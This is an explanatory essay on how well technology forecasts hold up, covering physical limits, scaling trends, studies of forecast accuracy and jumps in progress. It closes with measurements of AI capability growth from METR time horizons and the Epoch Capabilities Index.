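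Abbe's law still holds. With 193-nanometre light, one exposure still can't print lines that repeat more often than about every 70 nanometres. The forecasters had assumed that each layer of a chip would get a single exposure and that the mask would look like the finished pattern, but the law requires neither. The names of the chip generations also make the achievement look greater than it was, because they had stopped matching any particular measurement. For example, the finest wires on Intel's 14-nanometre chips repeat every 52 nanometres.

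In 2008 the only shorter wavelength still under consideration was *extreme ultraviolet* light, at 13.5 nanometres. SPIE noted that nobody had a powerful enough source or masks without defects. The Dutch company ASML eventually made a powerful enough source by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a glowing plasma. Mirrors have to focus the light, because glass absorbs it. TSMC and Samsung were selling chips made this way by 2019. Abbe's formula gives a smallest repeat distance of about 20 nanometres for a numerical aperture of 0.33, and about 12 for a newer machine with an aperture of 0.55. Only ASML makes the newer machine, which costs more than $300 million, so cost may stop this line of progress before diffraction does.

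Markov gives similar examples from other parts of a chip. The insulating layer inside transistors became only a few atoms thick, so current leaked through it and a few missing atoms could change how a transistor behaved. Fin-shaped transistors eased both problems because they work with a thicker layer. In 1995 an Intel researcher said wiring was the real limit on fast chips, and the number of wiring layers then grew from four in 2000 to sixteen. Markov's account of slow signals shows that wiring remains a serious problem. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* calls the demise of optical lithography a perennial topic.

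### Chess and Go

In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, which was about right. Many accounts misreport this as a prediction that computers would never play good chess. Dreyfus later insisted that he had only been describing the programs of the time. The paper criticized a 1957 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

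Hubert Dreyfus argued that good chess players see promising moves at a glance, while a program has to check the alternatives one by one and soon faces too many of them. A program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology beat him in 1967. Thirty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had underestimated how well checking alternatives would work on a fast enough machine, and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted a computer champion three decades too early.

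After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go fan Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. This was a sensible estimate for Deep Blue's method. A chess player has about 35 legal moves and a Go player more than 200, so looking four moves ahead involves about 1.5 million sequences in chess and at least 1.6 billion in Go. A rule for judging who is winning is also much harder to write for Go than for chess.

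DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, 19 years after Hut's estimate. AlphaGo used neural networks to guide its search, so in an earlier match it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hut had assumed a different technique, and he couldn't have known in 1997 how well this one would work.

### Limits that held

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines, which would run forever without fuel. It also stopped accepting solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including constructing a square with the same area as a given circle. Mathematicians proved during the next century that all three are impossible with ruler and compass. In the 1840s physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out machines that create energy from nothing. Newcomb thought flight might also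 be impossible, but he had no comparable proof.

Some machines take in heat and turn it into work. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot described the limit on their efficiency, which in modern terms is:

**greatest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)**

Both temperatures are in kelvins. If steam enters an engine at 600°C (873 K) and the surroundings are at 27°C (300 K), the engine can turn at most 66 per cent of the heat into work. No engine has ever beaten its Carnot limit, but efficiency has risen from less than 1 per cent in the first practical steam engines to about 64 per cent in the best gas power stations. Engineers also raised the limit by making the hot side hotter. For gas that enters a turbine at 1,600°C, the Carnot limit is 84 per cent.

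The speed of computer processors stalled for a different reason. In the 1970s Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how engineers could keep making transistors smaller without overheating the chip. Suppose that they shrink every dimension of a transistor to 70 per cent and lower the voltage to 70 per cent as well. The new transistor takes up half the area and can switch about 1.4 times as often. Switching energy depends on capacitance, which falls to 0.7, and on the square of the voltage, which falls to 0.49, so each switch uses only about a third as much energy. The power drawn by the same area of chip therefore stays the same:

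**2 (transistors) × 0.34 (energy per switch) × 1.4 (switches per second) ≈ 1**

This is *Dennard scaling*. It let clock speeds rise for decades without producing extra heat.

Dennard scaling ended around 2004 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. At room temperature, lowering the voltage at which a transistor turns on by 60 millivolts makes it leak at least ten times as much current when idle. If the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch falls only to 0.7, and the power drawn by each area of chip doubles with every generation:

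**2 × 0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 2**

In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor (4 billion cycles a second) because it would have needed awkward cooling. Markov reports that the industry once expected processors of the 45-nanometre generation to run at 10 gigahertz. When they arrived in the late 2000s, they ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. The fastest desktop processors reached 6 gigahertz in 2023, but only in short bursts.

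The 60-millivolt figure comes from the random thermal motion of electrons, so improving the ordinary transistor cannot get around it. A different kind of switch might, such as one Markov mentions that uses quantum tunnelling, but none has replaced the ordinary transistor in more than twenty years. Manufacturers instead put several slower processors on each chip. This did little to speed up programs that have to run one step at a time, but it suited neural networks, whose arithmetic is easy to divide among thousands of small circuits.

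The airspeed record has stood for even longer. The SR-71, an American spy plane, set it in July 1976 at 3,530 kilometres an hour. Astral Codex Ten attributes the stall to engines reaching their limit and to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop better ones. Heat was also a serious obstacle. Air heats up as it piles up against an aircraft's nose, and the temperature rise grows with the square of the speed. The air reaches nearly 400°C at the SR-71's top speed, which titanium can withstand, but it would reach about 1,500°C at six times the speed of sound.

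Engineers could still have built faster aircraft. By 1967, the X-15, a rocket plane launched from under a bomber's wing, had flown twice as fast as the SR-71, though its launch method disqualified it from the record. In 2004, an uncrewed American test aircraft, the X-43A, flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound for about ten seconds. But the main customer for very fast aircraft wanted photographs of other countries, and satellites could take those without risking a pilot.

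### Promises that failed

Optimists have been wrong about some of the same technologies. Badash and colleagues quote the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton, who wondered in 1900 whether radium would soon light people's bicycles. In 1922 the British scientist Francis Aston told the British Association that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back. Aston was right about the energy released by this process, nuclear fusion, which also powers the Sun. But a century later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to the public. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Rutherford's objection to proton beams, that they used far more energy than they returned, applies here too.

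Other forecasts came true late. According to Markov, a 2004 roadmap forecast quantum computers with 50 *qubits*, the quantum version of bits, by 2012. IBM announced one in 2017. Markov thinks forecasts like this and the one for 10-gigahertz processors went wrong because people counted on solutions long before anyone had developed them.

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, criticises a forecast about devices that let people control computers with their brains. Users could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, in 2006. Some people extended the trend and expected such devices to be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that they had ignored how much concentration each bit took. The forecast failed, but the concentration Nordmann described was a limit of one technique. In 2023 a team at Stanford University implanted electrodes in the brain of a woman who could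 no longer speak clearly and decoded her attempts to talk at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

### What the claims rested on

| Claim | Grounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can run forever without fuel or beat Carnot's limit | Laws of nature | Has held |
| Light of 193 nanometres can't make 65-nanometre features | A law of nature, plus the assumption of one exposure and a mask that looks like the circuit | Fell, though the law held |
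| No flying machine can carry a person far | Geometry, plus the assumption of an unchanged design | Fell within two years |
| Atomic power is moonshine | The poor results of one technique | Fell after 9 years |
| Go will take computers a century | The difficulty of searching through moves | Fell after 19 years |
| Processor clocks can't keep getting faster | Leakage in one kind of transistor | Has mostly held since 2004 |
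| Aircraft won't get much faster | Heat, cost and lack of demand | Has held since 1976 |

Claims that rested only on a law of nature have held. When an expert combined a law with an assumption about design, the claim failed once somebody dropped the assumption. Sometimes the assumption was visible in advance. Newcomb wrote that his law applied only to machines built on the same model, and the careful version of Rutherford's remark refers to the means available at the time. The claim that a language model can't do better than the people it imitates also depends on an assumption, because it is true only of a model that reproduces their mixture of answers exactly.

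Researchers can identify the assumption behind a limit without having a technique to get past it. Engineers have known for decades why ordinary transistors leak current, but they still use them. A technique's limit may last a few weeks or half a century, and nobody can tell which from its wording.

### Why famous mistakes prove little

Experts' mistakes about what is impossible are funnier and easier to remember than their correct claims, so the often-cited examples of Newcomb and Rutherford don't show that such claims are usually wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that experts call 100 things impossible and are right about 90. If people remember five of the ten mistakes and only one of the correct claims, five of the six claims they remember will be wrong, although the real error rate is one in ten.

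Some of Newcomb's claims about technical limits were correct but are now forgotten. He said it was futile to build a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow shell, because no known material would withstand the pressure outside, and nobody has flown one since. He doubted that airships would ordinarily carry passengers and freight, and he was right apart from a short period of luxury travel before the Second World War. He also recalled that Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the attempt absurd, but the scientists were right.

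He even anticipated the argument that people now use his mistake to support, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He was right to reject it, since his readers could learn very little about flight from past successes with railways and telegraphs.

The record also depends on when the claims are counted, which distorts it. A single working machine permanently refutes a claim of impossibility, but after a failed attempt, a later one may still succeed. So the longer people wait before counting, the more of these claims will have been refuted. Someone who checked Rutherford's remark in 1938, for example, would have marked it as correct.

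### What studies of forecasts have found

A fairer test is to check every forecast from a fixed source. Richard Albright did this in 2002 with a list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely to appear by the end of the 20th century. A panel judged that fewer than half had arrived by then. This doesn't prove that forecasters are too optimistic in general, because the list includes only inventions Kahn and Wiener expected and leaves out any they wrongly thought impossible.

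Studies of timing and cost forecasts can detect both overestimates and underestimates of progress. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked several hundred technology forecasts and found that the predicted dates were too late about as often as too early. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Numerical methods were best at predicting timing, while experts were best at predicting whether a development would happen at all. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. Both the experts and the statistical models underestimated progress for almost all of them, although the models came closer.

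Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would reach human-level intelligence. In 2012 they reported that more than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made, and that experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Because the expected date kept receding, these predictions are probably better evidence about forecasters than about AI.

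These results don't support a general rule that experts underestimate or overestimate technology. They also don't measure how often claims of impossibility fail, since none of these studies set out to sample such claims. Measuring that would require collecting every limit that engineers declared in, say, the journals of 1990, without knowing which ones had become famous, and then checking how each one turned out.

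Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than most. In Albright's study, about 80 per cent of the forecasts for computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference in 2018 when they checked predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Predictions about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about weapons and other physical equipment. One likely reason is that computing had improved at a steady rate for decades, so a forecaster could do well by extending the trend and assuming that engineers would find a way to keep it going.

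## How far can small improvements carry a technology?

Computing was easy to forecast because engineers kept making modest gains at a steady rate. Such gains *compound*, since each one multiplies those before it. A technology that gets 3 per cent better every month is about 1.4 times as good after a year (1.03¹²) and 35 times as good after ten years (1.03¹²⁰). If each month added only 3 per cent of the original performance, the technology would be 4.6 times as good after ten years. Small differences in the rate also compound, so the ten-year gain is 11-fold at 2 per cent a month and 111-fold at 4 per cent.

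Solar panels became much cheaper through small improvements that accumulated over decades. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The price fell 2,330-fold over 57 years, an average of only about 13 per cent a year.

Small gains can compound only as long as researchers keep finding new ones. Chip makers had to increase their research effort 18-fold to keep Moore's law going. They also had to develop a series of new techniques, because each one eventually stopped yielding gains.

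### A trend made of shorter curves

A long exponential trend is often a series of S-curves, in which the gains from each technique level off as the next one takes over. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for this pattern in chips that Fairchild and Intel released between 1959 and 2013. For each year, they used the chip with the most transistors per square millimetre.

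They found six waves. In each wave, transistor density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. They link the first wave to the planar transistor, which manufacturers could print on a flat piece of silicon, and the second to a new transistor design that nearly all later chips used. Changes in materials and layout drove the middle waves, and printing with deep ultraviolet light probably drove the last. Density levelled off at about 18 transistors per square millimetre after the first wave and at about 10 million after the sixth. Over the whole period, density doubled every 2.2 years on average, close to Moore's law, although growth was usually either much faster or close to zero.

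*The real cost of sequencing* describes the long trends in chip density and hard-drive storage as many S-curves added together. An engineer who looked at the chip figures during a flat stretch could have correctly concluded that the current technique was finished, but chips kept improving through later techniques.

Six S-curves have 18 adjustable numbers, enough to follow almost any bumpy line. Burg and Ausubel therefore used a score that penalises extra numbers, and the six S-curves still scored better than a pair of S-curves or a pair of exponentials. But their data come from two companies and include only one chip a year. The flat years may also reflect business decisions, since a company needs time to sell what it can already make before it pays for the next technique.

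A technology keeps improving only while engineers keep finding new techniques. Burg and Ausubel found that transistors had been shrinking much more slowly since 2000. In aviation, no new kind of engine has raised the airspeed record since 1976.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law states that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, had proposed a different rule in 1936:

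**each time total production doubles, the cost per unit falls by the same percentage**

Wright's law predicts a technology's progress from cumulative production, and Moore's law predicts it from time. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared these and four other rules using records of 10 to 39 years for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. For each technology, they fitted each rule to the data up to a past date and checked its forecasts against what happened next.

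Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

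The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of total production, and this total doubles every two years. Cost then falls by 20 per cent every two years, as Moore's law would predict.

Wright's law and Moore's law would give different predictions if the industry stopped growing. If a factory's yearly output stayed level, the next three doublings of total production would take about 3, 6 and 12 years. Wright's law predicts that progress would slow accordingly, while Moore's law predicts no change. Nagy and colleagues couldn't determine which is right, because annual production rarely fell in their data. A smooth trend may therefore depend on growth in spending that can't continue forever.

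### How fast a forecast goes wrong

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far anyone should trust such a trend. They treated cost as a *random walk with drift*:

**log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost + average yearly change + random shock**

They use logarithms so that equal steps stand for equal percentages. The average yearly change is the drift, and the shock covers everything else that happens in a year. Shocks persist in this model. If a shortage of materials raises the price, the trend resumes from the higher price and doesn't return to the old line. The forecast error therefore grows with distance:

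**typical error ≈ yearly noise × √(years ahead + years ahead² ÷ years of past data)**

The first term under the root comes from shocks that accumulate over time. The second arises because a forecaster must estimate the drift from a limited record, and the forecast error from a small mistake in that estimate grows every year.

For solar panels, the drift was −0.10, so prices fell by about 10 per cent a year. The yearly noise was 0.15, and the record covered 33 years. The typical error one year ahead is about 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, or 16 per cent. Seventeen years ahead, it is 0.15 × √(17 + 289 ÷ 33), or 0.76. Because good and bad years tend to come in runs, Farmer and Lafond's full formula raises this to 1.03, so the forecast price could easily be off by a factor of 2.8 in either direction. The table applies the full formula to a forecast made in 2013, when the price was $0.82.

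| Year | Central forecast | 95 per cent range | Chance that the price is no lower than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 | 5% |

The further ahead forecasters look, the more confident they can be that a technology's price will fall, but the less precisely they can predict by how much. In 2013, a forecaster could be 95 per cent sure that solar panels would be cheaper by 2030, but the highest price in the forecast range for 2030 was about 60 times the lowest.

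To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast used only six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. Some trends broke during the period, but not sharply or often enough to make the forecasts useless. In the longest forecasts, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted, although few technologies had records long enough to check this.

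Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. Transistor costs fell by about 39 per cent a year with a noise of 0.24, and DNA sequencing costs fell by about 57 per cent a year with a noise of 0.83. A ten-year forecast for a technology that improves this fast has a far wider range than one for solar panels.

### How often does progress jump?

A technology can also leap ahead of its trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched history for such leaps to judge whether AI might make one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures a leap by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, that would have taken 100 years, so the machine arrived 95 years early.

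*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It reports 88 jumps that each equalled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 39 of these equalled at least a century. Many of the older records were too patchy to show a clear trend, so the researchers also judged whether each jump really stood out. Only 14 of the 39 large jumps did, and ten events produced all 14.

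Some of the large jumps they measured were:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Great Eastern, a passenger ship of the 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the ocean | 2,085 |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Height of the tallest structure | about 10,000 |
| First non-stop flight across the Atlantic, 1919 | Speed at which a weapon could cross the ocean | 351 |
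| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

These jumps had different causes. The telegraph and the atomic bomb each relied on a physical effect that earlier devices hadn't used. The superconductor was a lucky find among many possible materials. The Great Eastern and the Eiffel Tower needed much less new science, and came about mainly because their backers decided to pay for something far bigger than anyone had built.

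The figures also look more dramatic than the inventions because they depend on how slow earlier progress was. The record for the tallest structure had risen so little since the pyramids that one tower could count as 10,000 years of progress. The same method would hardly ever show a large jump in a fast-moving field. If chip density doubles every two years, a chip a century ahead of its time would have to be about a million billion times as dense as expected.

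Whether a technology appears to have jumped ahead also depends on the trend line and the measure. AI Impacts found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships, each worth 10 to 100 years of progress, when it assumed steady exponential growth. It found none when it assumed that growth was speeding up. The same change shrank the Great Eastern's jump from 400 years to 11 or 13. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in energy per kilogram, but on weak evidence the group found no clear gain in energy per dollar. A reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to the whole approach, arguing that someone who picks the measure and the period can fit them to almost any story.

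Even so, the study is good evidence that progress is usually gradual. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and 26 of the 38 still had no large, clear one. On average, such jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. Some of the remaining 86 per cent came from smaller jumps, but trends chosen at random would probably show even fewer jumps.

A jump in performance can matter more for the faster progress it starts than for its own size. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The airspeed record had been rising by 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, when a British jet beat it by 19 years' worth of progress. The record then rose by 129 miles an hour each year until 1976, when it stopped rising. A forecast that extended either earlier trend would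 have missed the following decade's progress by much more than it missed the jump.

### Steps and long waits

Many technologies look much less orderly up close than a chain of S-curves. In 1992 the business scholar Clayton Christensen studied the parts inside disk drives. The parts did follow S-curves, but different companies' curves flattened at different levels. Some makers gave up on an older kind of part while others kept improving it and got far better performance from it. Christensen suggested that a technique sometimes stops improving because its makers expect it to and move their engineers elsewhere.

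Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, questioned the S-curve. They followed 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance typically stayed flat for years, rose sharply, then stayed flat again. For example, gas-discharge lamps stopped improving and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps. Sood and Tellis report that after almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again. Anyone who had taken the flat stretch for the top of an S-curve would have wrongly concluded that the technology had reached its limit.

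In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) compared ways of forecasting the performance of 25 technologies from 2005 to 2009. On a logarithmic scale, the median error was 0.45 for an exponential curve, 0.27 for a standard S-curve and 0.24 for the assumption of no improvement at all. Their own model, which predicts the size and timing of the next step in performance, had the lowest error, at 0.20. Incandescent bulbs improved by a step of 12 per cent about every 20 years on average, while magnetic storage gained about 42 per cent every 15 months.

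Smooth trends forecast well for Farmer and Lafond but badly for Sood and colleagues, probably partly because the two studies measured different things. Sood and colleagues recorded the best performance of any product on sale, which changes only when a company launches a better one. Farmer and Lafond mostly used cost, which can fall a little every year as a factory makes the same bulb more cheaply. The test by Sood and colleagues also covered only five years, too short for a slow trend to show up between steps.

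### The missing failures

A more serious weakness of the cost studies is that failed technologies rarely leave good records. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data on cost and production, so a product that its makers abandoned after three years couldn't qualify.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no significant improvement. One of these was nuclear power, whose electricity became two or three times more expensive in the US as the industry built more plants. Farmer and Lafond also point out that, adjusted for inflation, coal costs about as much as it did in 1890. Of the 53 technologies they kept, 39 are chemicals such as polystyrene and ammonia. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, a year before an oil crisis raised the price of the industry's raw materials.

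The two studies show that a technology that has been getting cheaper for years usually keeps getting cheaper if it survives, but they can't show how many promising technologies stall early. Even for established technologies, the results may be somewhat too optimistic, because anyone could check a forecast only if the data series continued for years afterward.

### When small gains reach a threshold

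Cost and density are easy to plot, but people mostly want to know what a technology will let them do. Farmer and Lafond consider a case where solar panels compete with a rival that costs a third as much and never gets cheaper. If the price of panels falls by 10 per cent a year, they should match the rival's price after about 11 years. The price falls at the same rate in the eleventh year as in the first, but that year's fall makes panels cheaper than the rival, so buyers who care only about price all switch.

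*Technology Evolution* (2001) argued that most research on technological change concentrated on supply and neglected what buyers want. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that MIT's *Technology Review* had a poor record of picking breakthroughs. It suggests watching how new products become affordable as parts such as computer chips steadily improve.

A threshold can also come from the way a system works. An aircraft engine with 90 per cent of the power needed for take-off doesn't provide 90 per cent of a flight. Similarly, suppose that a machine has 100 parts and works only if every part does. Engineers make the parts more reliable at a steady pace, cutting failures tenfold every few years:

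| Each part works | The whole machine works |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time | about once in 38,000 tries |
| 99% | 37% of the time |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

The failure rate of the parts falls in a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The machine is useless at first, becomes usable within two steps, and then hardly changes, although the parts keep improving at the same rate. To predict when the machine will become useful, a forecaster needs to know both how fast the parts are improving and how many must work together. The number of parts may be unknown for a task that no machine has done before.

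## How fast has AI improved, and in what size of steps?

One bad step can ruin a long task, so the testing organisation METR measures progress by how long a task can get before AI fails at it more often than not.

### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR's measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

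1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon.

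As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the curve uses the logarithm of the human time. In ordinary minutes, it has this form:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50 per cent horizon)ᵏ)**

The exponent k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the chance of success is one half for any value of k.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. METR's human testers were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

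The table gives the main results. All but the last come from estimates that METR (2026) published in January.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
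| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | too wide to rely on |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, which is small compared with the ranges in the last column.

METR added Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the curve of its success rate against task length crosses 50 per cent at a length where there are hardly any tasks to fix its position.

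From 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in roughly three years.

### Seven months, four months or three?

The doubling time depends on where the count starts. These are METR's estimates from January 2026:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The differences compound quickly. From a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, two years of growth at the slowest rate gives about 70 hours, or less than two working weeks, while the fastest rate gives about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks.

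The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of tasks. With its earlier set of 170 tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new set lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made the trend steeper. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35 per cent and GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, although neither model had changed.

Nearly all of these tasks are about computers. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR used less robust data to look at other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating ordinary software. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly across domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

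METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That would be tenfold growth a year, between the two faster rates in the table. The figures are second-hand but consistent with the May reading, since at that pace a horizon of 16 hours would reach 40 hours in just under five months.

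### Half the time and four times in five

Most employers would want a worker to succeed at more than half of their tasks, so METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, gives METR's first estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent.

Those two numbers give a k of about 0.8. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, GPT-5 would be 95 per cent reliable only on tasks of under four minutes, and 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

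The 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap between them amounts to a delay. GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon is about 5.5 times its 80 per cent horizon, or 2.5 doublings. If horizons double every four months, AI progress should turn a task that AI can do half the time into one it can do 80 per cent of the time in about ten months.

Random slips explain only part of the gap. If every minute of work carried the same small risk of a fatal mistake, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The measured figure is 25 minutes, which suggests that tasks that take people the same time differ a lot in difficulty for the model. METR's results support this. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

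Reducing mistakes still matters a great deal for lengthening the horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better reasoning and better use of tools. If a model makes a fatal mistake in 1 per cent of its steps, it completes half of all tasks that are 69 steps long. If the rate falls to 0.5 per cent, its horizon doubles to 138 steps.

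### One scale for many tests

Time horizons cover mostly programming. A broader measure has to combine different benchmarks, and Epoch AI finds that these tend to last only one to three years before the best models score close to the maximum. A test that separated the models of 2023 probably can't do so for those of 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by linking more than 50 benchmarks. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and chooses the values that best match all the known scores:

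**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))**

Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a third model that took both of their tests. The zero point and unit size of the resulting scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI gave GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in one edition of the index and 126.2 in a later one. By its count as of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and GPT-6 Astra then raised it to 167. The record has risen in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models in September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

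An example helps to show what a point is worth. In an older edition of the index, GPT-5 nano scored about 139 and solved 8 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics. GPT-5 mini scored three points more and solved 19 per cent. Two models are too few for a proper fit, but putting them into the formula gives a steepness of about 0.3 per point. Steady progress of 14 points a year would then produce these scores:

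| Time | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| Start | 1% |
| After 6 months | 10% |
| After 1 year | 50% |
| After 18 months | 90% |
| After 2 years | 99% |

Someone who followed only this test would see almost no progress, then a breakthrough, then a plateau, even though the model's ability would have risen by seven points every half-year.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that test how efficiently AI picks up new skills, is becoming obsolete even faster. The best model scored below 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that this result relied on special software around the model. With the foundation's neutral software, which allows a fair comparison, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a rise of more than 61 percentage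 points in six months.

### How large is a step?

Epoch AI's list of record-setting models can be used to measure each step. The record rose 16 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026. This count includes only the best model released on any one day.

| Period | New records | Total gain, in points | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
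| September to December 2024 | 2 | 12.7 | 6.6 |
| 2025 | 7 | 12.4 | 2.8 |
| January to April 2026 | 3 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

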